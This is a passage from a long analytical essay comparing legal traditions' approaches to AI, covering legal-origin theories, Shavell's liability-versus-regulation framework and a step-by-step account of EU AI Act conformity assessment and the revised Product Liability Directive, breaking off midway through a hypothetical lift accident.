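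Klerman and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by studying countries where they don't match. Belgium and the Netherlands, for instance, ran colonies that ended up with French-type law but never had French administrators. The resulting criticism, as Bradford and colleagues summarise it, is that former British colonies were already richer than former French ones when the Europeans arrived, so it is unsurprising that they are richer now. The 2008 replies were written too early to answer this criticism.

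The choice of law may itself have depended on the economy a colony was expected to have. Burset (2020) shows that eighteenth-century British observers thought English law would turn a territory into a commercial colony like those in North America, while keeping the existing law would enrich the empire but leave the local people poor. Officials who believed this had a reason to choose a colony's law to suit their plans for it. If they did, later differences between colonies might come from those plans rather than from the law.

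*Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws* (Chang, Chilton and colleagues, 2024) found that sharing a coloniser had roughly twice the effect on the similarity of countries' laws today that sharing a legal family had. For AI, this suggests comparing former colonies of the same power, but it doesn't help much with France, Germany or Britain, which were colonisers themselves.

### Attitudes to uncertainty

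Some researchers think legal rules reflect culture. People who distrust strangers or dislike taking chances might elect governments that check things in advance, whatever their legal system. La Porta and colleagues tested this on one set of rules, the rights of lenders when a borrower can't repay. They ran the comparison eleven times, each time adding one cultural measure, such as the proportion of Catholics or the share of people who think children should be obedient. They conclude that none of these measures reduces the effect of legal origin by much.

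Their table supports this for ten of the eleven measures. The exception is an index of "uncertainty avoidance", or how uncomfortable a country's people are with unclear and unpredictable situations. When that index is in the regression, the estimated French effect is about half what it is with the other cultural measures for the same 52 countries, and it is no longer statistically significant. The index isn't significant either, so the result doesn't show that culture is the real cause. Legal origin and uncertainty avoidance may overlap too much to separate in so small a sample. Still, unease about uncertainty is the attitude most likely to matter for a new and poorly understood technology.

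The cultural explanation is also hard to refute, depending on what culture includes. La Porta and colleagues agree that culture matters if it means beliefs about law and the role of the state, since their own theory is about how lawyers and officials pass on such beliefs. A French tradition of expecting the state to prevent harm would support both their theory and the cultural explanation.

### Coding mistakes and copied laws

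The most direct criticism is that some of the original differences never existed. The legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the laws behind the economists' 1998 finding that common-law countries protect investors better. According to Bradford and colleagues, the relationship with legal family disappeared once Spamann corrected errors in the coding of those laws. La Porta and colleagues had already switched to different measures of shareholder protection by 2008. Spamann's corrections don't affect the count of steps for opening a business.

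Researchers comparing AI laws could make the same mistake. A duty to "assess" a system before release could be a formality or something close to a licence, and a researcher who expects France to be strict may interpret that duty as stricter in the French text than in the British one. Bradford and colleagues reduced this risk by using data on property and antitrust law that other researchers had collected for purposes unrelated to legal families.

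One study compared every possible pair of 91 countries (4,095 pairs) and scored each from −1 for opposite laws to +1 for identical ones. In property law, pairs from the same legal family averaged 0.34 and other pairs 0.27. In antitrust law, both kinds of pair averaged 0.43. Antitrust laws were more alike overall, probably because most countries adopted them after 1990 and modelled them on those of the European Union or the United States.

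The difference could also come from countries copying each other's laws rather than from their legal traditions. A legislature that needs a law on an unfamiliar subject can copy one from whichever government regulated it first, whatever that government's legal family.

### Which risks suit lawsuits

All these explanations assume that the important differences are between countries. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell started from the activity instead, and asked when society does better to regulate a risk in advance and when it should make people pay for the harm afterwards. He found that four things matter:

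1. **Knowledge.** If the people running the activity understand its risks better than officials do, liability is preferable, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
2. **Ability to pay.** Someone who couldn't pay for all the harm has too little reason to prevent it.
3. **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each have lost too little to bother suing.
4. **Administrative cost.** An inspector costs money every year, while a court costs money only when something has gone wrong.

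Some simple arithmetic shows how the second and third weaken the effect of liability. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. A developer that thinks only about money will compare the cost with its own expected saving:

reduction in probability × chance of losing a lawsuit × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

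A small developer with $50 million in assets and an even chance of losing in court would save 0.001 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $25,000, in expected damages by running the test, so it skips it. A company worth $500 billion would save $5 million, so it runs the test.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) objects that inability to pay is mainly a problem with small firms, whereas governments often regulate large ones. That is a fair point about most industries, but an AI disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, a test that prevented $10 billion of expected harm would save even the $500 billion company only $250 million in expected damages.

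The hiring tool that turned Ana down and a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus give very different answers to the four questions:

| | Small developer's hiring tool | Possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer, who chose the training data. Favours liability. | Unclear. The developer knows the model, but officials may know more about the danger. |
| Could it pay? | Yes for Ana, perhaps not for thousands of applicants. | No. Favours regulation. |
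| Would anyone sue it? | Often not, since applicants rarely learn why they lost. Favours regulation. | Perhaps not. Investigators may be unable to trace the harm, and many victims may be dead. Favours regulation. |
| What would administration cost? | A great deal, if officials examine every small tool. Favours liability. | Little compared with the harm, if only a few companies build such models. Favours regulation. |

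For the hiring tool the answers are mixed, and a government might reasonably rely on lawsuits while requiring employers to tell applicants that software ranked them. For the catastrophe almost all the answers favour control before release, in the United States as much as in France. The country matters only indirectly, through what its courts and agencies can do. If claimants can't obtain a developer's records, as in many civil-law courts, a lawsuit is less likely to succeed and the case for regulation is stronger. If a country's agencies have no AI engineers, it has less reason to trust its own inspections.

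Shavell thought that practice broadly fitted this analysis, because governments mostly leave ordinary accidents to the courts and regulate serious dangers to health and the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he showed mathematically that neither liability nor regulation alone leads companies to take the right precautions. Regulators know too little about each risk, and companies take too little care when they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. Using both is generally best. For example, an agency can require a basic test of every hiring tool, and the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer with unusually poor data do more.

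So a government that follows Shavell's advice will license some AI systems and also let injured people sue, whereas the two-part hypothesis implies a trade-off between licensing and lawsuits.

### When companies could buy the courts

The United States is the obvious problem for the claim that common-law countries prefer courts to agencies. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer 2010) notes that American and European societies are both far more regulated than they were a century earlier. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001) tried to explain why regulation grew in the United States.

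Before 1900, American courts dealt with industrial accidents, unsafe food and medicine, and unfair railway prices. Between 1887 and 1917, agencies took over much of this work. Congress created a commission to supervise the railways in 1887. In 1906, it gave the commission the power to set rates and passed a law on food and drug safety.

According to Glaeser and Shleifer, the courts had failed because large companies could defeat almost anyone who sued them. They hired better lawyers and delayed cases for years, and some also used illegal methods. Standard Oil's opponents accused it of bribing witnesses and destroying evidence, and two rival railway barons each had judges who issued orders on request. Injured workers had to prove that their employer was negligent, and lost if they or a colleague had also been careless. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months'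 pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that liability is easier to corrupt than regulation because it concentrates the cost in one rare, large payment. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would lead to $10 million in damages. A regulator could instead make the company spend $100,000 on a precaution. The expected cost is the same, but after an accident the company would spend up to $10 million to escape the judgment, while it would never spend more than $100,000 to avoid taking the precaution. If corrupting a judge or an inspector costs $1 million, the company would corrupt the judge but comply with the regulation.

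Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that the best approach depends on how well a country's institutions resist pressure. Liability works best where nobody can buy the courts, and regulation is better where the courts are somewhat vulnerable. Where companies can corrupt everyone, the government may do least damage by making no rules. In the version published two years later (2003), they also considered combining lawsuits and regulation.

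The history is hard to reconcile with Shavell's point about ability to pay. American companies became much richer in those decades and could better afford to compensate their victims, so on that ground alone the country should have relied more on lawsuits. Glaeser and Shleifer explain why it relied on them less. However, much of their evidence comes from campaigning journalists of the time, and a single country's history can't rule out other causes, such as the greater complexity of industrial products.

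*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, argues that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is always the better choice. This seems right, since an AI company may be able to influence its regulators by offering them jobs, without bribing anyone. Still, Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning suggests that pressure to control AI before release will grow, including in common-law countries, as AI companies become much wealthier than the people suing them.

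### Unpredictable courts

Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe conditions under which advance rules would encourage innovation, though companies usually complain that such rules slow it. Their argument depends on courts making mistakes and on inventors keeping only part of the value they create.

A medical AI tool might be worth $10 million to society but earn its developer only $1 million. Even with the safest possible design, it would have a 5 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million. The expected harm would be $5 million, so society would gain $5 million on average if the tool were built. The developer would have taken all reasonable care, so a perfect court would never find it negligent. But if juries wrongly blamed careful developers in a quarter of such accidents, the developer could expect to pay 0.05 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $1.25 million. That is more than it would earn,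 so it would not build the tool.

A regulator could solve this by examining the design beforehand. If it found the design safe, the law would limit what the developer pays after an accident. Schwartzstein and Shleifer calculate that approval should remove liability completely when the activity is valuable enough to society, and otherwise only reduce the damages. They suggest full protection might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aeroplanes.

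The argument assumes that regulators can tell safe designs from unsafe ones more often than not. That may be a reasonable assumption for a narrow diagnostic tool, but it's a strong one for a general-purpose model whose developers don't fully understand it. The argument also assumes that the government can't subsidise the tool.

If Schwartzstein and Shleifer are right, the country with the least predictable verdicts has the most to gain from requiring approval of AI systems before release, and its AI companies may themselves ask for this requirement.

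### Litigation as an American habit

American courts are less predictable than most, and this may have little to do with common law. In the 2001 book *Adversarial Legalism*, the political scientist Robert Kagan describes an American way of making and enforcing policy through lawsuits that the parties' lawyers control. In other rich democracies, including Britain, officials and professional judges have more power over the process and settle more disputes without a courtroom fight.

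Several features of American law encourage people to sue. Juries decide many civil cases and can award large sums, including punitive damages. Each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, and a claimant's lawyer will often work for a share of the winnings. In England, the loser generally pays much of the winner's costs, and juries rarely decide civil cases. Although both are common-law countries, someone with a weak claim and no money is far more likely to sue in the United States.

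Kagan attributes the habit to American politics. Since the 1960s, Americans have wanted the government to protect them from pollution, discrimination and dangerous products, but have also distrusted strong central government. Congress responded with ambitious laws that private citizens could enforce in court.

Adversarial legalism is also compatible with regulation, since a country can require approval in advance and still have every approval challenged in court. In one of Kagan's cases, plans to deepen the harbour at Oakland, California, for bigger ships stalled for years while agencies and opponents fought over where to dump the mud. The lawsuits were partly about permits.

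### What each explanation predicts for AI

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal family | Civil-law countries demand more before release, and common-law countries make it easier to recover money afterwards. | Countries from the same family differ as much as countries from different ones. |
| Politics | AI rules depend on who governs and change after elections. | Rules stay the same when opposing parties alternate in power. |
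| Political accountability | Legal family matters in countries with strong limits on government and hardly at all in autocracies. | The gap between families is just as wide among autocracies. |
| Colonial history | Former colonies of the same power have similar AI laws, even if their legal families differ. | Such countries resemble each other only when they also share a legal family. |
| Culture | Countries uneasy about uncertainty demand more in advance. | Countries with similar attitudes but different legal families have very different rules. |
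| Copying | New AI laws follow the EU or another early regulator. | Countries copy only from their own legal family. |
| Type of risk (Shavell) | Governments everywhere check the most dangerous systems and leave most others to liability, often using both. | A country treats a chatbot and a surgical robot alike. |
| Subverted courts (Glaeser and Shleifer) | Advance control increases where AI companies can outspend the people they harm. | Claimants regularly beat the largest companies, and governments regulate those companies anyway. |
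| Court errors (Schwartzstein and Shleifer) | Where verdicts are unpredictable, valuable products get advance approval and protection from lawsuits. | Approval is commonest where courts are most reliable. |
| Adversarial legalism | The United States has many AI lawsuits and other common-law countries have few. | British, Canadian or Indian courts are as busy with AI as American ones. |

Some of these explanations will be hard to tell apart. Most EU members have civil law, and all of them must follow the same AI regulation, so a strict rule in France could come from its legal family, its culture or EU law. Britain is more informative because it shares a legal family with the United States but not the American style of litigation, and it no longer has to follow EU law. Comparing different products within one country is better still. If the American government approves medical devices before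 sale but lets companies release chatbots without approval, legal family can't explain the difference, since it is the same for both.

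## The EU AI Act

Most European Union members have civil law, so EU legislation is a natural place to check whether civil-law countries control AI in advance. The EU adopted its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act and now helps to enforce it. According to the Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, the Act was the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its most demanding parts to December 2027 and August 2028.

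The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, and leaves most other systems alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products.

### The hiring tool's route to market

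Suppose the company whose software rejected Ana launches it in the EU in 2028, when the rules for hiring software will apply. Under the Act, the company is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer".

The company starts by classifying its own product. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The fourth, employment, includes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts tools that perform only a minor task and pose no significant risk, but it never exempts tools that profile people, for instance by using personal data to predict how well they will work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so it is high-risk. A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and must register it.

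Next comes risk management, under Article 9. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against measures it has chosen in advance. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has to repeat the exercise throughout the tool's life. Article 10 adds a duty to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to correct them. A careful developer would probably discover the penalty for employment gaps at this stage. Some checks for bias need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, and Article 4a permits this under strict safeguards if other data won't do. (Sex isn't in that legal category, so a check for unfairness to women doesn't need the exception.)

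The tool must also keep automatic logs, come with proper instructions and let a person override its rankings (Articles 12 to 14), and it must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose (Article 15). The company collects the evidence in a technical file that describes the design, the data and the test results (Article 11 and Annex IV). It must have the file ready before the first sale and keep it for ten years afterwards. Officials can demand to see the file, but the company doesn't have to send it to anyone unless they do.

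Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. For hiring software, the European Commission's *Article 43*, the official text of the rule, prescribes "internal control", with no role for an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Under *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the company checks its quality management against Article 17 and its technical file against the requirements, then confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool match the file.

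If satisfied, the company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim (Article 47). It adds the CE marking, the same mark used on toys and kettles (Article 48), and enters itself and the tool in a public EU database (Article 49). It can then sell the tool without waiting for anyone to approve the entry.

Under Djankov and colleagues' counting method, this route has only one procedure, the database entry, though the developer may have spent months on tests and paperwork beforehand.

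### After the sale

The company must keep collecting information about how the tool performs (Article 72). Employers also have duties, including telling applicants that they are using the tool (Article 26). Ana could ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision (Article 86) and complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85), the national body that polices products already on sale.

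If the tool breaks EU discrimination law, the breach probably counts as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company would then have to report it within 15 days of learning of it (Article 73). The authority can demand the technical file and the training data, and under some conditions the source code. It can also order the company to repair, withdraw or recall the tool.

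Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines under Article 99 as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for most breaches. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure, which would be €300,000 for a developer with a turnover of €10 million.

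The amendment extended the lower ceiling on fines to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the medium-sized category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for most breaches fell from €15 million to €3 million. Whether Ana could win compensation depends on liability law.

### Which systems need an outside check

Companies assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III: employment, critical infrastructure, education, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. For example, a company that makes software to help police judge the reliability of evidence certifies its own product. All seven areas score 3 on the 0 to 4 scale for control before release.

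Biometrics is the exception. It covers remote identification of people, for example by their faces, sorting people by physical characteristics, and emotion recognition. A maker may assess such a system itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which counts as a 4. The standards are late, so most makers of biometric systems would need a notified body if the rules applied today.

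The notified body examines the maker's quality management and technical file under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, and keeps checking the quality management after approving it. The maker needs a certificate from the notified body to sell the system, but can choose among these bodies, which are often private firms. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority, a public body, assesses it instead.

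Article 75(1e) in the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for testing and assessing high-risk systems before sale if they need an outside assessment and fall under the Office's supervision. A developer of general-purpose models that used its own model to build an emotion-recognition product could be in this position. It would apply to the Commission, which must pass the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf.

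AI in regulated products follows the law for the product. Section A of Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft. An AI safety component in such a product is high-risk if the product law already requires an outside conformity assessment, and the assessor then checks the AI requirements at the same time. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor by following harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards that cover the AI requirements to skip the assessor. This group therefore scores 4 in most cases and 3 in some.

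Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where the Act leaves nearly everything to the laws specific to each product. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B as well.

The Commission can make the system stricter without a new act of Parliament. Article 43(6) lets it require assessment by a notified body in any of the seven self-assessed areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The hiring tool could then move from 3 to 4.

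### Bans that nobody checks in advance

Article 5 prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, the untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. If Ana's developer added a feature that guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would probably break the ban on emotion recognition.

A ban is stricter than a licence in one way, because no test or certificate can make the product legal. But companies decide for themselves whether a ban applies to their products, and officials act only after a company gets this wrong. The procedure is therefore the same as for a 1 on the scale, but the fines are the Act's highest, at up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

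The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or a general image generator for which such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, unless the general generator has adequate safeguards. The second prohibition is in effect a design rule, because companies have to build in safeguards before release, though nobody inspects those safeguards first.

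### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Article 53). These duties score 2 because they amount to disclosure.

The most advanced models have additional rules. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will be met, so the Commission may hear of a model while it is still in development. Under Article 55 the provider has to test the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A 3 fits best because providers assess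 their own models, although the Act has no CE marking or declaration of conformity for a model.

Most of these providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives more detail on how to comply. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study for the European Commission, the code requires each signatory to state in its safety framework who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. A regulator can check such a document much more easily than it can check the model.

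However, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. It can notify the Commission, finish its own tests and release the model without waiting for a reply.

### How much of this is licensing

| Group | Who checks before release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary AI systems | Nobody | 0 |
| Chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50) | Nobody, but companies must inform users | 1 |
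| Prohibited uses (Article 5) | Nobody, and release is illegal | 1 for procedure |
| General-purpose models | Nobody, but the provider must document the model | 2 |
| The most advanced general-purpose models | The provider, which also notifies the Commission | 3 |
| Hiring and the six other self-assessed areas | The provider | 3 |
| Biometrics, with standards fully applied | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 3 or 4 |
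| Biometrics, without them | A notified body, or a public authority for police and migration | 4 |
| AI safety components in Section A products | Usually a notified body | Mostly 4 |

Very little of the Act amounts to licensing in the strict sense, meaning approval by a public authority. Biometric systems for police and migration authorities come closest, followed by systems that must go through the AI Office. A notified body's certificate has much the same effect on a company's launch date, so other biometric systems and many products could reasonably be described as privately licensed. Hiring tools, credit-scoring systems and general-purpose models are not licensed in either sense.

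The Act does require official permission in some cases, but these involve testing AI, using it, or making exceptions to the rules. Police normally need advance authorisation from a court or an independent authority each time they use live facial recognition in public (Article 5). A company that wants to test an unfinished high-risk system on real people generally needs approval from the market surveillance authority, though under Article 60 approval can be assumed if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) notes that Article 46 lets an authority allow a system onto the market before it has been assessed, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

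### What applies now and what comes later

Article 113 of the Act, as amended, sets most of the dates below. They also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models |
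| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of everything already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products in Annex I |

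The first four rows describe the law as of early December 2026. Ana's developer could therefore sell its hiring tool today without taking any of the steps above, although general discrimination and privacy law would still apply. The EU's score for hiring software is now close to 0 and will rise to 3 in a year.

Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers of older general-purpose models extra time to comply. They generally have until 2 August 2027 for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

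The equivalent rule for high-risk systems is much more generous. Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, including later copies of them, unless their design changes significantly. So if the developer first sells its tool in March 2027 and leaves the design alone, it can still sell the tool in 2030 without a technical file or a declaration of conformity. Only tools for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030. In practice the exemption may not last long, because companies often update AI products and a significant design change ends it.

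### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before those duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules on these models, so French and Irish regulators have no power to enforce them.

The AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers apply after a release, though a company that expects a recall might delay the release. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice, with the formal powers to be used only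 if those dialogues fail.

The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems. To inspect the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily income for each day of delay. For a company with an income of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €500,000 a day.

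It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission does have outside help. Its August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

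### Lighter or only later

In the recitals, which give the reasons for a regulation, the EU attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. These problems compound each other because, without standards, makers of biometric systems would all have to use notified bodies, and countries have been slow to set up the system for designating them.

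Supporters say the amendment simplifies the Act without changing its substance. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as helping companies while maintaining the law's "main provisions and risk-based approach".

Some of the changes clearly lighten the rules. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would be dangerous. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified technical file. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's requirements, though the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. For products such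 as medical devices and toys, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a mechanism that limits the AI Act where the product's own law already has similar AI requirements.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline doesn't reduce those demands.

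Raposo is mostly right about the hiring tool. From December 2027, a new tool will still need risk management, a bias check, a technical file, a self-assessment, a declaration and an entry in the database. The amendment removed none of these steps for hiring tools, but it did more than postpone the requirements for machinery and mid-sized companies.

But the delay also has a permanent effect, because systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt. The rules for hiring software were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies have gained 16 more months to launch tools that may never have to meet them. The amendment also made the Act stricter in some ways, by adding a prohibition and giving the AI Office more powers.

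### Civil law or the single market

The main alternative to the legal-family explanation is that the EU regulated AI the way it already regulated lifts and toys, because it wanted a single market for AI products.

The wording of the Act supports the rival explanation, that the Act grew out of product law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that many of the Act's definitions come from existing product law. The definition of a market surveillance authority refers to a 2019 regulation on product checks, and that of a harmonised standard refers to a 2012 regulation on standards. Notified bodies and the CE marking, which the Act also uses, predate both regulations.

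European governments agreed on the basis of this system in 1985. National product rules were obstructing trade, so they decided that EU law would set only essential requirements for each type of product and leave the technical details to standards bodies. A manufacturer could then sell one design in every member state. Two of the ten member states at the time, Britain and Ireland, had common law, so the system didn't come only from civil-law countries.

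The Act is also a single-market law, based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) notes in its recitals that some countries were already exploring their own AI rules, and raises the concern that differences between them would fragment the market. The Act therefore stops member states from restricting AI systems further unless it explicitly allows this. For example, France generally can't add its own licence for credit-scoring software, even if it has a strong habit of regulating.

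The pattern of outside checks is perhaps better evidence, because the two explanations predict different patterns. Apart from biometrics, the Act requires outside assessment only where older product law does. Lifts already needed a notified body, so the AI safety component of a lift may need one too. But a developer can release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon after only its own assessment. If a civil-law preference for official control had shaped the Act, we would expect it to require public approval for the systems that legislators feared most. The Act's pattern is also hard to reconcile with Shavell's advice on possible catastrophes.

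Ireland is a common-law country, and the Act binds it as fully as it binds France. Like every EU regulation, the 2026 one is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A developer in Dublin takes the same steps as one in Paris, so both countries get the same scores in the table above. Ireland's AI law resembles France's and differs from that of other common-law countries because Ireland is in the EU. Researchers who counted each EU country as a separate civil-law country with strict AI rules would be counting a single decision more than twenty times.

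Civil law may still have had a deeper influence. Most of the governments that approved the Act come from that tradition, and the economists' theory predicts that lawmakers will reuse familiar tools. But the familiar tool here dates from the 1980s and relies mostly on manufacturers' own declarations, which makes it very different from the notaries and certificates that French founders faced in 1999.

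A country's legal family might still matter where the Act leaves decisions to national governments. They choose and fund their own market surveillance authorities and set their own penalties, within the Act's ceilings. Article 2(11) also lets them keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, so France could go further than Ireland on software for managing staff. The Act's rules on hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to compare how the two countries enforce them.

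## European liability for defective AI

The EU's main law for compensating people injured by AI products is the Product Liability Directive, since the AI Act doesn't provide compensation. The 1985 version of the directive made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. A revised version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, while products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The revised directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but a correction moved it by a day, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith.

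### Software as a product

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software supplied without a device. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a phone, in a lift or in the cloud, and it treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold, and a company remains liable if its product can develop unexpected behaviour and does so.

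Manufacturers could previously avoid liability for a defect introduced by an update if they proved that it probably arose after the sale. The new directive keeps this defence, but not for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of safety updates when these are within the manufacturer's control. An owner who carelessly ignores an update may get less compensation or none.

If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative, so a representative in Dublin could have to compensate someone injured in Lisbon.

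The directive leaves out free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. It also leaves out information, which may make it unclear whether a chatbot's answers are covered. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue the same if the chatbot told someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine. The injured person could reply that the answer comes from the way the software works. That seems the better argument, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

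### Losses that don't count

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. It also adds the loss of private data. *Wist een software-update je foto's?*, a Dutch news summary from Welingelichte Kringen (2026), gives the example of a faulty product that wipes someone's photos from a hard drive. The victim can also claim lost income and expenses caused by the injury or damage. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage and national ceilings on compensation, such as Germany's limit of €85 million for all injuries from one defect.

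Ana, the accountant whom the hiring tool rejected, would get no help from these rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU state that discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability under the directive on their own. She would have to use discrimination law. Once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Her claim against the developer would be harder.

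The same problem arises with financial losses from AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by their own AI agents. The directive wouldn't change that, although it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable if the agent injures someone, even if the company wasn't at fault.

### A broken hip under both laws

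Marta is 74, walks with a frame and lives in a block of flats in Munich. An AI system controls the lift doors in her building, using a camera to judge when people have finished getting in. The lift went into service in 2029, after the AI Act's rules for such products began to apply. In May 2030 the manufacturer sends out an update to make the doors close sooner. In June they start to close while Marta is in the doorway, and she falls and breaks her hip. She wants €50,000 for care at home, changes to her flat, pain and suffering, and a smashed phone worth €400, but the manufacturer says she tripped.

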